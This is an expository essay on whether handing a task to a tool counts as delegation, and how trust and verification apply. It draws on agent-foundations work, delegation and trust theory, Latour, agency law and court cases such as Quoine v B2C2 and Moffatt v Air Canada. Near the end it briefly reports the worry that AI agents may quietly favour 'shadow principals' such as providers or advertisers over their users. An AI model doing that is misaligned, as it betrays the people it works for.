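# Delegation to tools: trust and verification when the delegate is not an agent

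## Agents, tools and the handing over of tasks

In delegation, one party, the principal, hands a task to another, the delegate, and acts on the result. Most of what economists, lawyers and philosophers have written about delegation concerns delegates who are people or organisations. But people also hand tasks to tools, such as calculators, autopilots and programs that run unattended overnight. These fields give different answers about whether this is literally delegation and how anyone can know that a tool will do its task properly.

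The owner of a small shop lets regular customers buy on account and bills them at the end of each month. She can add up the bills herself or hire a clerk to do it. She can also write a billing program, run it on the sales records and print the output.

Whether she uses the clerk, the program or her own arithmetic, she acts on the totals without the working in front of her. The clerk does his sums in the back room, and the program runs inside a machine. If she does the sums herself, she posts the bills a week later, relying on her memory of having done them. She uses the totals to charge people, chase late payers and decide how much stock she can afford, so a wrong total does the same damage wherever it came from.

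The clerk, though, has interests. He would like higher pay and a shorter day, and he may be tempted to leave a friend's purchases off the bill. He can agree to the job, refuse it, or ask about an entry that looks odd. If he is careless, the shopkeeper can blame him and eventually dismiss him. The program has no such interests, and nobody asks for its consent. If someone enters four hundred loaves of bread by mistake, it will bill the customer for them unless its author included a check for such errors. Blaming the program would be pointless, so the shopkeeper would look for whoever wrote the faulty line of code, who in this case is herself.

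### Terms

An agent is a system that has goals and chooses its actions because of what they will bring about. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) starts its formal definition from much the same idea, that an agent picks an action because it expects a certain outcome and finds that outcome desirable. The paper contrasts a firm that sets its price to maximise profit with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, whereas the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. The paper also lists seven earlier characterisations of agents, which vary a good deal in strictness, though the clerk is an agent under all of them. Dennett required only that an observer can usefully understand the behaviour as an attempt to optimise some objective, which on a generous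 reading might include a billing program. Ngo's requirements included self-awareness and planning.

Economists and lawyers use "agent" differently, to mean a party who does work on another's behalf. *Agency Theory* quotes Eisenhardt's 1989 description, in which "one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent)". In this usage, the clerk becomes an agent by taking the job, whereas in the sense given above, he and the shopkeeper were both agents already. To avoid confusion, this report uses "delegate" for whoever or whatever receives the task. Whether a tool can be a delegate is in dispute. The principal is the party who hands over the work and whose goal it is meant to serve.

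A tool is a made thing that serves someone's goal by performing a function and has no goals of its own. The first part of this definition is close to the standard philosophical definition of an artifact, which according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* is an object made intentionally to accomplish some purpose. Software can qualify even though it is intangible. Some philosophers, such as Randall Dipert, also distinguish tools from instruments. For Dipert, a stone that someone grabs to hammer with is only an instrument, and it becomes a tool once someone has shaped it for hammering.

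Biologists who study tool use in animals have had more trouble defining "tool". Dani and Ramsey (2025), in *Tool Use Beyond Humans*, report no consensus definition, though the classical ones share a structure in which a user applies a tool to a target. Most of that literature now refers to a definition by Shumaker and colleagues, which is broad enough to include a macaque holding up an infant to ward off an attacker. The infant then counts as a tool, so the clause about having no goals is needed to distinguish tools from agents. The definition is also narrow, because it requires the user to hold the tool and manipulate it directly. Shumaker and colleagues class a hunter's rifle as a "construction", partly because the hunter does not handle the bullet, and they would presumably class a billing program the same way. Yet those are the cases that raise the question of delegation. Few people would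 say that a carpenter delegates to a hammer while swinging it, but they may be tempted to say so of something that keeps working after the user has let go.

Another account comes from agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they can reason about the world and themselves. *What is a Tool?*, a 2024 essay, begins with the gaps in people's plans, which are subproblems that the planner expects to manage and puts off until later. Some gaps recur in similar form across many plans, and a tool makes a whole cluster of them easy to deal with, as a screwdriver does for plans that involve a screw. A tool must also leave the rest of the plan alone. For example, a screwdriver for tight corners in wooden houses must not shoot flames out of the back. The shopkeeper has a recurring gap too, because every month he or she must find out what each customer owes. A program that filled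 this gap but scrambled the stock records would be a poor tool, even if it calculated the amounts correctly.

Reliance is acting on the expectation that something will perform. The philosopher Richard Holton held that to rely on something happening, a person need only plan on its happening, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* adds that the person may still have doubts. A shopkeeper who orders stock with money she expects her bills to bring in relies on the totals, even if she is nervous about them. Most philosophers take trust to be reliance with some further ingredient, but they disagree about what that ingredient is, which bears on whether anyone can trust a tool.

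A specification is the stated requirement against which someone checks a tool or a result. The billing program's specification might require it to multiply quantity by price for every item on each customer's bill, add tax at the current rate, and subtract payments received. Turner, whose account appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, describes a specification as having "correctness jurisdiction" over the artefact. When a program and its specification differ, the programmer normally revises the program to match the specification, whereas a modeller revises a model to match the system it describes. A specification can still fail to capture what its writer intended. If the shopkeeper forgot to mention returned goods, the program can meet her specification and overcharge everyone who brought something back.

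Verification is establishing that a tool, or one of its results, meets the specification. Computer scientists do this by mathematical proof, by testing, or, in many practical cases, by both. Testing means running the program and comparing what it does with what the specification requires. The shopkeeper can also ignore how the program works and add up one bill again by hand, but this checks only that bill. None of these methods will expose the missing rule about returns, except by luck, because the rule is not in the specification.

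### The question in agent foundations

*Robust Delegation*, which Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant wrote in 2018 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on the theory of AI safety, discusses the choice between doing, handing over and building. It concerns an agent that is part of the world it acts on and much smaller than that world. Such an agent may not be capable enough to achieve its goals, and may be unable even to think well enough about them. It can make tools, make successor agents (later or newly built agents that are to carry on its goals), or learn and grow over time. Making tools or successors is worthwhile only if they are more capable than the agent. Demski and Garrabrant write that this situation "gives rise to a special type of principal/agent problem".

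"Embedded Agency" describes the problem as one between an initial agent and a successor agent. The initial agent decides exactly what the successor looks like, the successor is much more intelligent, and the difficulty is getting it to robustly pursue the initial agent's goals. The paper gives three examples: a human who builds an AI system to help with human goals, an agent that wants to be able to trust its future selves, and an AI system that builds a successor more intelligent than itself. It also gives two comparisons without AI, royal succession and organisations that must keep to their purpose over time. None of these cases involves making a tool in the sense of a thing without goals.

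Tools come up once more in the longer version of the work, *Embedded Agency*. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) write in the introduction that one can think about robust delegation for an agent that learns over time, one that makes a significant self-improvement, or one "just trying to make a powerful tool". They do not describe how the problem would look in the last case.

Garrabrant was aware of part of the imbalance. In a comment on the forum version, Demski and Garrabrant's *Robust Delegation* (2018), he granted that the text opens with how agents grow and learn but mostly discusses "this two agent problem". He argued that the difference is superficial. To an agent that is part of its environment, its own future self is another part of that environment, so making a successor and preserving its own goals are the same problem. That may well be right about successors and learning, but he mentions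 only those two and omits tools, which came first in the original list. Extending his argument to tools would require a further argument, because a tool has no goals that could match or differ from its maker's.

The billing program fits about half of the description. Like the initial agent, the shopkeeper decides exactly what she makes, whereas she can only choose a clerk from among the applicants. But the program, though better than she is at one narrow job, is not more intelligent than she is. So it is an open question how much of a theory about designing cleverer agents applies to it.

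### Delegation, trust and verification

Writers on the subject often combine three questions: whether handing work to a tool is delegation, whether the attitude of the person who does so is trust, and whether anyone can verify that the tool does what it should. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, puts all three into a single definition. It defines intelligent delegation as a sequence of decisions about allocating tasks that also includes the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, clear specifications, and mechanisms for establishing trust between the parties. This is a sensible list of what a careful organisation should arrange, but as a definition of delegation it would exclude the billing program, which cannot take on responsibility and is not obviously something with which one establishes trust.

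The same authors describe cases in which some of the components are present without the others. They accept that an advanced AI agent could delegate to a specialist machine-learning model "without any notable agency". Delegation can be "trustless", they note, where a task is easy to verify, such as a mathematical proof or formally checked code, while open-ended research requires either a highly trustworthy delegate or expensive oversight. They normally reserve the term "delegation" for tasks above the level a subroutine would handle, though they add that outsourcing these simpler tasks still takes some care. The shopkeeper's program is somewhere near that boundary.

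In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999) count the principal's trust among the conditions of delegating. For them, trust consists of wanting the result, believing that the other party can and will produce it in time, and preferring to get it that way. They treat checking as a further action in the plan, which the principal can do herself, assign to the delegate or a third party, or give up.

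In the shop, the three questions have separate answers. Suppose the shopkeeper suspects her clerk of favouring his friends, but hires him because nobody else applied and rechecks every bill he adds up. She has delegated the work and verified the results, but she does not trust him. Suppose instead that she took over a billing program from the previous owner and has posted its totals for ten years without verifying them. She relies on it heavily, but whether she trusts it depends on what trust is. She can also check sums she did herself, which is verification without delegation.

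Verification may even reduce trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust, people can reduce the risk of relying on others by monitoring or constraining them, but perhaps past some threshold, the more they do so, the less trust there is. If that also holds for tools, the shopkeeper would have nothing left to trust the program for once she could check it completely, and her question would then be how much time and money the check takes.

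Whether a program can be a delegate, whether it needs checking, and who is responsible when something goes wrong are separate questions. If a program cannot be a delegate, perhaps because it cannot consent, that does not mean a shopkeeper who uses it can skip checking it. A proof that the program meets its specification also does not settle who should refund a customer when the specification was wrong.

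### The main views

Falcone and Castelfranchi hold that to delegate is to include another's action in one's own plan, and that at this basic level the other party need not have a mind. Common-law lawyers require more. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) defines agency by the assent of both parties, and the textbook author Kleinberger (2011) writes that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent. Philosophers of trust who follow Annette Baier hold that people can rely on an object such as an alarm clock but cannot trust it. Demski and Garrabrant's opening list suggests that building a tool and building a successor are versions of the same problem.

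Tomašev and colleagues think that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda of the kind studied in economics under principal-agent theory, but that a badly specified objective can still lead them away from what the principal wants. Their remark about trustless delegation points to a view more common in computer science, that when a result is easy to check, it hardly matters what produced it. Kenton and colleagues doubt that agents and tools can always be cleanly separated, since the distinction often blurs in practice and even humans can be "manipulable like tools" in some contexts.

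## The view that a tool is a delegate because it has a part in someone's plan

The best argument for counting a tool as a delegate starts from the principal's plan. The shopkeeper plans to add up each customer's purchases at the end of the month, print the bills and post them. If she gives the adding up to the program or to the clerk, her plan still contains that step, but she no longer intends to do it herself. On this view, to delegate is to change one's plan in this way, and the delegate is whatever now does the step.

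Falcone and Castelfranchi worked this view out in detail. They point out that the two parties need not interact, because the delegation can exist in the mind of only one of them. So the delegate can be what they call a non-cognitive agent, such as the billing program, which does something useful without having beliefs or goals.

The principal always delegates a pair, an action and its result. Delegating an action includes delegating some result of it, and delegating a result includes delegating at least one action that will produce it, even if the principal has no idea which.

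### Weak delegation

Weak delegation is counting on another's behaviour as a step in one's own plan, with no request or agreement. Falcone and Castelfranchi give six conditions for it, and the shopkeeper meets all of them when she uses the program:

- (a) The principal has the completion of the task as a goal. The shopkeeper wants correct totals.
- (b) She believes that something else has the power to complete it. She wrote the program to add up bills and has seen it do so.
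- (c) She believes that it will do so in time. A run takes a few minutes, and the bills go out tomorrow.
- (d) She prefers to get the task done this way. The alternative is an evening with a calculator.
- (e) Getting it done through the program is now her goal.
- (f) She has the goal of not doing it herself.

Falcone and Castelfranchi count the first four conditions as the principal's trust and the last two as her decision to rely on the delegate. They add a further condition, (c-bis), that the principal must believe the delegate intends to do the task. This applies only "in the case that B is a cognitive agent", where B is the delegate. The shopkeeper must therefore believe that the clerk intends to finish the bills, but she needs no such belief about the program. The other conditions concern only her own wants and beliefs, so the program's lack of wants and beliefs does not disqualify it.

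The last condition also explains why it sounds wrong to say that a carpenter delegates to a hammer. The carpenter swinging the hammer intends to drive the nail himself.

Falcone and Castelfranchi's description of weak delegation fits the billing program badly. They say the principal exploits a "fully autonomous action" of the other party, passively awaiting it and doing nothing to influence it. That suits a shopkeeper who plans on the street lamps coming on at dusk. But the billing program does nothing until she runs it, and she decided how it works. She still meets the six conditions, since none of them rules out influence, but the description seems to have been written with other cases in mind.

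*Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022), a later paper from the Rome institute where both men worked, instead lists tools among an agent's own resources, and it includes external resources in an agent's power to reach a goal. A shopkeeper who owns a working billing program then has the power to produce the totals herself. She would depend on another agent only if she needed something that the other had and she lacked. On this view, the program is part of what she can do, and there is no other party for her to delegate to.

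The 2022 model shows who depends on whom, so it makes sense there to count an owned tool's work as its owner's. The older description is more useful for planning, because the program can fail while the shopkeeper is asleep, and in ways that she would not have failed. A plan that lists the totals as her own work omits this risk.

### Strict delegation

In strict delegation, the principal hands over a task with the other party's knowledge and agreement. Falcone and Castelfranchi list ten things that the two must then mutually believe. Six concern the principal and largely repeat the conditions above. The other four are that the delegate believes it can do the task, believes the principal wants the task done, is committed to her to do it, and intends to do it for her.

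A program with no beliefs, commitments or intentions fails all four. It also fails the other six, because the beliefs have to be mutual. The shopkeeper can want her totals, but the program cannot believe that she wants them. A "job accepted" message on the screen would show only that the program has received the file.

Strict delegation also requires what Falcone and Castelfranchi call adoption, meaning that the delegate has a goal because the principal has it, and only for as long as she does. Suppose the shop floods on Tuesday and the shopkeeper decides to waive this month's bills. A clerk who has adopted her goal will stop work when he hears of her decision. If she has scheduled the program for Wednesday night, it will run anyway unless she cancels it.

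So the claim that a tool can be a delegate applies only to weak delegation, and some writers would reject even that. *Delegation as a communicative act* treats delegation as something the principal communicates to the delegate, and looks for its essential features in the conditions under which such an act succeeds. By that definition, weak delegation is not delegation, because it requires no communication. Lawyers who require consent would agree. Falcone and Castelfranchi start with weak delegation because they want to build a theory of cooperation from its simplest parts, and one party relying on another is simpler than a contract.

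### Open and closed delegation

Principals also differ in how much they spell out. In closed delegation, the principal specifies the task completely and expects the delegate only to carry out elementary actions. In open delegation, she specifies a result and leaves the method to the delegate. Delegation can fall anywhere between the two. A principal can also leave open whether and when to act. "Send a reminder once a bill is sixty days overdue" gives the condition in full, whereas "send a reminder if it seems called for" leaves the delegate to determine when that is.

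In open delegation, the delegate always has to do more than the job itself. It has to search for a plan and apply it, and sometimes choose between alternatives. Falcone and Castelfranchi say that a delegate has discretion when some decision about the task has passed to it. Principals often have to allow this because the right method depends on current, local facts that they cannot know in advance. But the better a delegate is at solving problems for itself, the more likely it is to produce a result the principal did not expect.

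The billing program follows a fixed method, but suppose the shopkeeper also buys a route planner, which takes a list of addresses and finds a short delivery round. She specifies the result, and the software searches through possible rounds and selects one. Some decision about the task is left to the planner, so this is open delegation by Falcone and Castelfranchi's definition, even though the planner has no interest in short rounds. They may not have had such software in mind, since they write of the delegate using its knowledge and intelligence and contrast a real collaborator with "a simple tool". But their definition of openness does not mention goals.

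On this definition, whether a delegation is open or closed depends on what the principal believes she is handing over. When the shopkeeper runs the billing program she wrote, she has every step in mind, so the delegation is closed. If she sells the shop to someone who knows only that the program produces bills, the new owner's delegation is open, although the program has not changed. Openness therefore measures how much the principal left unspecified, and it is a poor guide to whether the delegate is an agent.

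Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, warn against delegation so open that the delegate has to make choices it is unable to make. A principal can easily make this mistake with a tool. If someone enters four hundred loaves instead of four, the billing program bills for four hundred. The 1999 paper calls this literal help, which is exactly what the principal delegated and no more. A clerk who realises that the customer bought four loaves, and bills for four, gives critical help. He achieves the result the shopkeeper wanted by departing from the method she laid down. If she was relying on the program to correct such mistakes, she has left open a decision that nobody will make.

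### Who does the checking

Falcone and Castelfranchi list four ways a principal can assign the checking of a task, and all four are possible with a tool.

A shopkeeper who delegates her billing to a program can leave the checking to it as well. The program might add up the month's sales once by customer and once by day, and stop if the totals differ. That would catch a purchase missing from one of the sums, but not a wrong tax rate used in both. She can instead give the checking to a third party, such as a bookkeeper or a program that someone else wrote, or keep it and add up some of the bills again herself. She can also give up checking and post the bills unread. The choice need not be explicit, and she may have given up checking without ever thinking about it.

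Checking can change how a person works, but not how a tool works. In *Trust and control*, Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish control that pushes the delegate to avoid mistakes from control that limits the damage after a mistake. They point out that control can increase trust by making the delegate more willing or more effective. A clerk who knows that the shopkeeper checks his work may take more care with it. The program will produce the same totals whether or not anyone checks them, so checking is worthwhile only if someone then corrects the bill or the code.

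### The degree of trust

Castelfranchi and Falcone object to economists who reduce trust to a subjective probability, but they do think that trust comes in degrees, and their 2000 paper gives a formula:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × actual performance

Each factor is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the principal holds a belief. Opportunity is the belief that circumstances will allow the delegate to do the task, ability is the belief that the delegate is competent to do it, and actual performance is the belief that the delegate will do it. If the delegate is a cognitive agent, actual performance is the product of intention and persistence, because an agent that intends to do a task may still give up halfway.

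Suppose the shopkeeper is 95% sure that the computer will be working and the sales records complete, 98% sure that the program can calculate the bills correctly, and 99% sure that it will run to the end. Her degree of trust in it is 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.92. Suppose she gives the clerk the same figures for opportunity and ability, with 0.97 for his intention to do the job properly and 0.95 for his persistence. Her degree of trust in him is about 0.86. She delegates if her degree of trust exceeds a threshold, which depends partly on the value of the goal, according to Falcone, Piunti and colleagues in *From Manifesta to Krypta*. With a threshold of 0.9, she would use the program and not the clerk.

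Castelfranchi and Falcone care more about the factors than about their product, because the same product can call for different remedies. If opportunity is low, the shopkeeper should fix the computer or the records, and if ability is low, she should correct the code or train the clerk. Better pay might motivate an unwilling clerk, but there is no equivalent remedy for the program. Falcone and colleagues say that trusting a cognitive agent requires a theory of its mind, while trusting a tool requires a theory of how it functions.

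Multiplying the factors makes sense only if they are independent, which Castelfranchi and Falcone simply assume. The assumption hardly matters for a single run of the billing program, because the probability that all three factors hold must be between 0.92 and 0.95 however they are related. It matters much more when the beliefs are weaker. Three factors of 0.6 give a product of about 0.22, but the true probability could be anything from 0 to 0.6.

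The assumption also hides a difference between programs and people. A clerk can have the skill to do a task and still be unwilling to do it, but little can stop a program from performing if the computer is working, the records are complete and the code is sound. For a program, the third factor therefore partly repeats doubts that have already been counted.

The formula also deals with only one task at a time. The shopkeeper's 2% doubt about the program's ability is mostly doubt about whether it has a bug. Her figure for any one month is the same whether the program has a separate 2% chance of going wrong each month or a 2% chance of having one bug that affects every month's bills, but the chance of a year without errors differs. With separate monthly chances, it is 0.98 to the twelfth power, or about 78%. With one possible bug, it is 98%, but in the remaining 2% of cases all twelve months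 are wrong.

### The door-closer

Latour (1992), in *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, gives a broader, sociological version of the view, using a door as his example. He suggests finding out what a thing does by imagining what people would have to do without it. Without hinges, anyone who wanted to enter the building would have to knock a hole in the wall and then brick it up again. With hinges, they only have to push the door gently. Latour uses the word "delegation" for this change from a large effort to a small one, and says that the carpenter has delegated the work to the hinge.

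Hinges do not make people shut the door, so the building can have either a porter or an automatic door-closer. Latour notices that the effort of delegating comes at different times for people and things. A porter who has been reliable for two months may still fail the next day, and keeping him to the job takes as much effort as it did at the start. With a hinge, nearly all the effort comes at installation, and after that it needs only a little oil. The billing program is like the hinge, since most of the shopkeeper's work came before the first run. But a device can still fail after it is installed. The Paris door-closer broke down when its spring failed, and someone put up a notice saying that it was on strike.

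Latour thinks people delegate "values, duties, and ethics" to things, as well as physical work. A door with a strong spring hits anyone who is slow, so it imposes a rule about how to walk through it. A hydraulic closer is gentler, but Latour's small nephews and his grandmother could not push the door open against it. His best example is a key used in Berlin, where tenants kept forgetting to lock the street door behind them. Locksmiths designed a key that the tenant has to push right through the lock and can take out on the other side only after locking the door again. The shopkeeper could similarly have her program block further credit to anyone sixty days behind with a bill, including a friend for whom the clerk might make an exception.

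These examples show that a person can use a thing to enforce a rule without the thing agreeing to anything. It is less clear that the thing has taken over a duty. As Latour admits, a tenant can turn the Berlin key while the door is open, and the bolt then stops the door from closing, so anyone can walk in. A porter with orders to keep strangers out would see the problem. The locksmiths built an action into the lock, but the purpose of that action remained theirs and the landlord's.

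Latour would probably reject this criticism, because he does not accept that anyone can separate "real" delegation from the "mere" projection of human traits onto things. He uses the word "actant" for anything that acts, whether it is a porter or a spring. Collins and Yearley accused him of bringing back technical determinism, roughly the idea that technology dictates how people live. Latour and Callon replied in *Don't throw the Baby out with the Bath school!* (1992) that their approach was the only way out of difficulties the critics had made for themselves. Whoever was right, Latour's door is weak evidence that tools can be delegates, because his vocabulary already counts porters and springs as delegates by definition.

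### Sheltering under a tree

Someone caught in a shower waits under a tree until the rain stops. She wants to stay dry, and she believes that the tree can keep the rain off and will continue to do so for ten minutes. She prefers this to running home. She plans to use the tree to stay dry and does not intend to put up a shelter herself. The tree has no intentions, but the condition about the delegate's intention applies only to cognitive agents. All six conditions for weak delegation seem to hold, which would mean that she has delegated to the tree.

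Hardly anyone would say that the person under the tree has delegated a task to it. Requiring a delegate to act would exclude the tree, but it would also exclude Latour's hinge, and it would not exclude the sun, which is certainly doing something when people hang out washing to dry. Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish trusting that something will happen from trusting in whatever brings it about. A walker who leaves her umbrella at home because she expects a dry day has only the first kind of trust. This distinction does not exclude the tree, however, because the person under it has picked out a particular tree and has a view about what it can do.

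Falcone and Castelfranchi could accept the result. *Principles of Trust for MAS* (Castelfranchi and Falcone 1998), on multi-agent systems, treats reliance on objects and tools as the most basic form of trust and works up from there to the social forms. Weak delegation to a tree would then be the lowest case on that scale. This position is consistent, but it makes the conclusion about tools less interesting. People who walk down the street would be delegating to the pavement, so calling the billing program a delegate would not distinguish it from the pavement.

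A defender of the view might reply that the tree was already there, whereas somebody made the program to add up bills. The job came first, and the maker designed the program to do it, as Latour's carpenter did with the hinge. Because design fixes a thing's function in advance, it also sets a standard of failure. A program that gets a total wrong has not met its specification, whereas a tree that lets the rain through has not malfunctioned.

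The difference is real, and it suits the program better than the talk of passively awaiting an autonomous action. But it is an extra condition, since none of the six conditions concerns where the delegate came from, and it does not always give sensible results. The shopkeeper might use the program's printout to see which days of the month are busiest, a use nobody designed it for. If delegation depends on the function the maker fixed, she delegates when she uses the printout for billing but not when she uses it to study her trade, though both uses may rely on the same run of the program. The defender could reply that it is enough for the user to give the thing a function at the time, but the person sheltering from the rain does that too, so the tree would again count as a delegate.

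The reply works better as a reason to narrow the view than as a defence of it as it stands. If weak delegation covers only things made to a specification and used for the purpose they were made for, it excludes trees and pavements but still includes the billing program. Falcone and Castelfranchi's questions about how much to leave open, who should check and which factor is weakest are then worth asking about every remaining case. But building a tool cannot supply the other half of strict delegation, which is the delegate's acceptance of the task. The program accepted nothing when the shopkeeper gave it its function, as the clerk did when taking the job.

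## The view that only an agent can be a delegate

If the shopkeeper's clerk or program adds up the bills wrongly, the customer has a claim against the shop. The shopkeeper can also demand an explanation from the clerk, so two people answer for the clerk's mistake, but only the shopkeeper answers for the program's.

People who deny that a tool can be a delegate hold that delegation gives someone the authority to act and makes that person answerable for using it properly. A program cannot accept an obligation, so nobody can impose one on it. On this view, a shopkeeper who runs a billing program is doing the billing herself, using better equipment.

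### Agency in law

The common law of agency is the most detailed version of the view. Under the American Law Institute's definition, both sides assent to the delegate acting "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control". The relationship is also fiduciary, meaning that the delegate must put the principal's interests ahead of his own when doing the job.

The clerk meets all of these conditions. The program works for the shopkeeper's benefit and is under her control, probably more completely than the clerk is, but it cannot assent and has no interests of its own to put after hers.

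Benefit alone does not create an agency, even between people. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes *Batzel v. Smith*, in which a website operator posted an email accusing a woman of owning paintings looted in the Second World War. She sued the operator and the site's sponsor, which had given the site $8,000. The judges all agreed that the sponsor was not liable for the operator's actions, because it had no right to control what he published. The sponsor presumably hoped to gain from the site, but nearly everyone who signs a contract hopes to gain from it. Even so, the sponsor's reliance on the operator might well count as weak delegation.

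Authority also depends on what the delegate reasonably believes. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine a boss who tells an assistant to get a document to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the post office $75. The boss never mentioned FedEx, but the assistant could reasonably believe that the instruction covered it, so he probably had authority and the boss must repay him. An assistant who goes beyond his authority may have to bear the cost himself. This test is hard to apply to a program, which has no beliefs about what its user would accept.

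### Programs as instrumentalities

In comment e to section 1.04, which defines a "person", the Institute states that "a computer program is not capable of acting as a principal or ..." (quoted in Powell, *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*). It classes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", though it qualifies this with "at present". An instrumentality is a thing that a person uses to change their own legal position, as someone uses a pen to sign a lease.

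Both parties to an agency must be persons, meaning anyone or anything that can hold legal rights and owe legal duties, including individuals, corporations and governments. The notes to the section cite a 2000 article by Joseph Sommer, who argued that a programmed machine owes no duties, cannot be a party to a lawsuit, has no interests and merely follows its programming.

Agency law supports a stricter claim than the one in this section's title, namely that only someone who can owe duties can be a delegate. The same notes classify dogs as instrumentalities, citing a case in which a dog counted as a dangerous weapon under an armed-robbery statute, but they also acknowledge that animals have purposes and desires of their own. A sheepdog has goals, and is an agent in that sense, but it cannot legally be the farmer's delegate. A corporation can be a delegate because a statute gives it rights and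 duties.

Powell thinks some software should qualify. He argues that the comment was written with only automated systems in mind, which follow their programming in conditions someone foresaw. In his view, systems that can plan and handle unexpected events deserve to be recognized as persons. As a fallback, he points to Shawn Bayern's proposal to set up a limited liability company with no members and put the software in control of it. The company would be a legal person, but the duties would belong to the company, and state legislatures could block the arrangement by amending their company statutes.

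DeMott puts a program in the same class as a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. If it malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, agency law treats the user like the owner of any other broken machine. The user can therefore be liable where an employer would not be. An employer may escape liability for harm that an employee does on a "frolic" of his own, outside the scope of the job, but the user of a program has no such defence because a program cannot go on a frolic. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act calls software that transacts without human review an "electronic agent", but its official commentary likewise describes such software as a machine and as the tool of whoever uses it.

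### Quoine v B2C2

When a human delegate makes a contract, the law can attribute his knowledge to his principal. A program has no knowledge to attribute, so a court needs some other way to decide what its user knew. This was a central problem in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and a trading program that placed about 98% of the orders meant to keep the market active. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program, which could then no longer get prices from other exchanges. Soon few orders remained. Based on those, the exchange's software calculated that two traders might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed, and it automatically placed orders to buy ether for them at the best price available.

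That price came from B2C2, another trading firm. Its director Maxime Boonen had written its software to use a fixed price of 10 bitcoin for one ether whenever there were too few orders to calculate a price from. On 19 April the two systems made 13 trades at roughly 250 times the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin, and B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

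Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the two traders had believed they were buying at close to the market price, and because Boonen knew or should have known of their mistake. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so Quoine asked the court to imagine the parties meeting on a trading floor just before the deal. The majority refused because the parties had chosen to contract through programs and had not kept any right to review the results.

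Both programs were deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. The majority therefore looked at what the programmer knew, from the time he wrote the code until the trades took place. They asked whether Boonen had set his price knowing that only someone making a mistake would ever accept it, and intending to profit from the mistake. The trial judge had found that he had not, and that his main purpose was to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The majority also held that the traders' mistake was about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contract. The trades were valid, and Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by cancelling them.

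Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, agreed that there was no mistake about a term, but he would have let Quoine set the trades aside under the court's more flexible equitable powers. Any human who saw the trades would have realised that something had broken. B2C2 itself emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Mance thought Boonen obviously could not have foreseen these particular trades when he wrote the code. He preferred to ask what B2C2 would have thought had it known the circumstances at the time.

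The majority attributes no knowledge to either program, which fits the view that programs are instruments. But its reasoning also shows an advantage of using a program. If B2C2 had employed a night trader instead, he would have noticed that someone was paying 250 times the market price, and Quoine could have argued that his knowledge was the firm's. The majority's test would apply to a firm that learned of an error and let its software carry on trading, but it gives firms little reason to check for errors.

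It is also unclear how far the decision extends. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that might be said to have "a mind of its own". Boonen was also a director of B2C2, so it was natural to treat his knowledge as the company's. A shopkeeper who buys her software has no such tie to its programmer. Stocker and Lehr, writing in the *Network Law Review*, note that most people probably do not program the AI agents that act for them, and that such software may quietly favour "shadow principals", such as its provider or advertisers. It would be odd to count those parties' knowledge as the shopkeeper's.

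### Moffatt v Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page on the site where Air Canada stated that the reduction could not be claimed after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back for $1,630.36 and applied for a partial refund. Air Canada refused, although one of its staff admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

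The case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body, as *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it, whether from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

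Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. Customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

Air Canada's argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a person, because businesses are often liable for what their employees tell customers. Treating the chatbot as an employee rather than a tool would have helped the airline only if the chatbot's responsibility replaced the airline's, which an employee's responsibility does not normally do.

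However, the award depended on Air Canada's lack of care, and the tribunal did not explain how much care would have been enough. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. An airline that could show it had tested its chatbot thoroughly would have a better defence, and if that defence succeeded, the customer would bear the loss.

### Recent work on AI systems

Desai and Riedl apply the legal argument to current AI agents, by which they mean software that can carry out tasks such as booking a holiday. They say these are tools and cannot consent to a relationship with their users. Agency law also disciplines delegates by threatening them with lost pay, lawsuits or prosecution, and these threats do not deter software. Desai and Riedl fear that legal personhood for software would shield companies from liability, and cite Air Canada's defence as an example.

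They still find agency law useful as a list of problems to solve by other means. For example, a human delegate can withhold something he should report to the principal, but a developer can write software that has little room to disobey. Sellers can also limit what an AI agent buys online, because no purchase goes through unless the seller's system accepts the order. Greater control may therefore partly compensate a tool's user for having nobody else to hold responsible.

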